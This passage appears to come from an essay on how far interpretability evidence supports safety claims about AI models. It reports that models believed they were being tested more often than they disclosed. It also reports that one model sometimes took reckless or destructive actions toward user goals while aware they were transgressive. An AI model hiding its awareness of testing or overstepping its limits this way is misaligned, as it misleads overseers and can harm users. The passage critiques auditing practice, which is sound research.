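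Anthropic has also developed a method that translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, during safety testing, the method suggested that two models believed they were being tested more often than they disclosed. According to a technical account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers used independent methods to corroborate their findings from the audit of one of these models, Claude Opus 4.6. This helps rule out the possibility that the new method invented them.

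These are mostly claims that something is present in the model, the kind that interpretability supports best. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

Corroborating an explanation doesn't show how many others fit equally well, and release documents don't seem to report this as standard practice. Developers could start by retraining the autoencoder with several random seeds and reporting whether the features they cite reappear. They could also report the most plausible alternative interpretation of each feature and the test that counted against it.

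Overall judgements about risk are harder to support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", compared with a model that Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This describes what the tests found, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model has no such properties. As with the missing deception circuit, the reader needs to know what the tests covered. Outside auditors usually can't look for rival explanations themselves because current rules don't give them access to the models' weights and activations, as Seth and Sankarapu point out.
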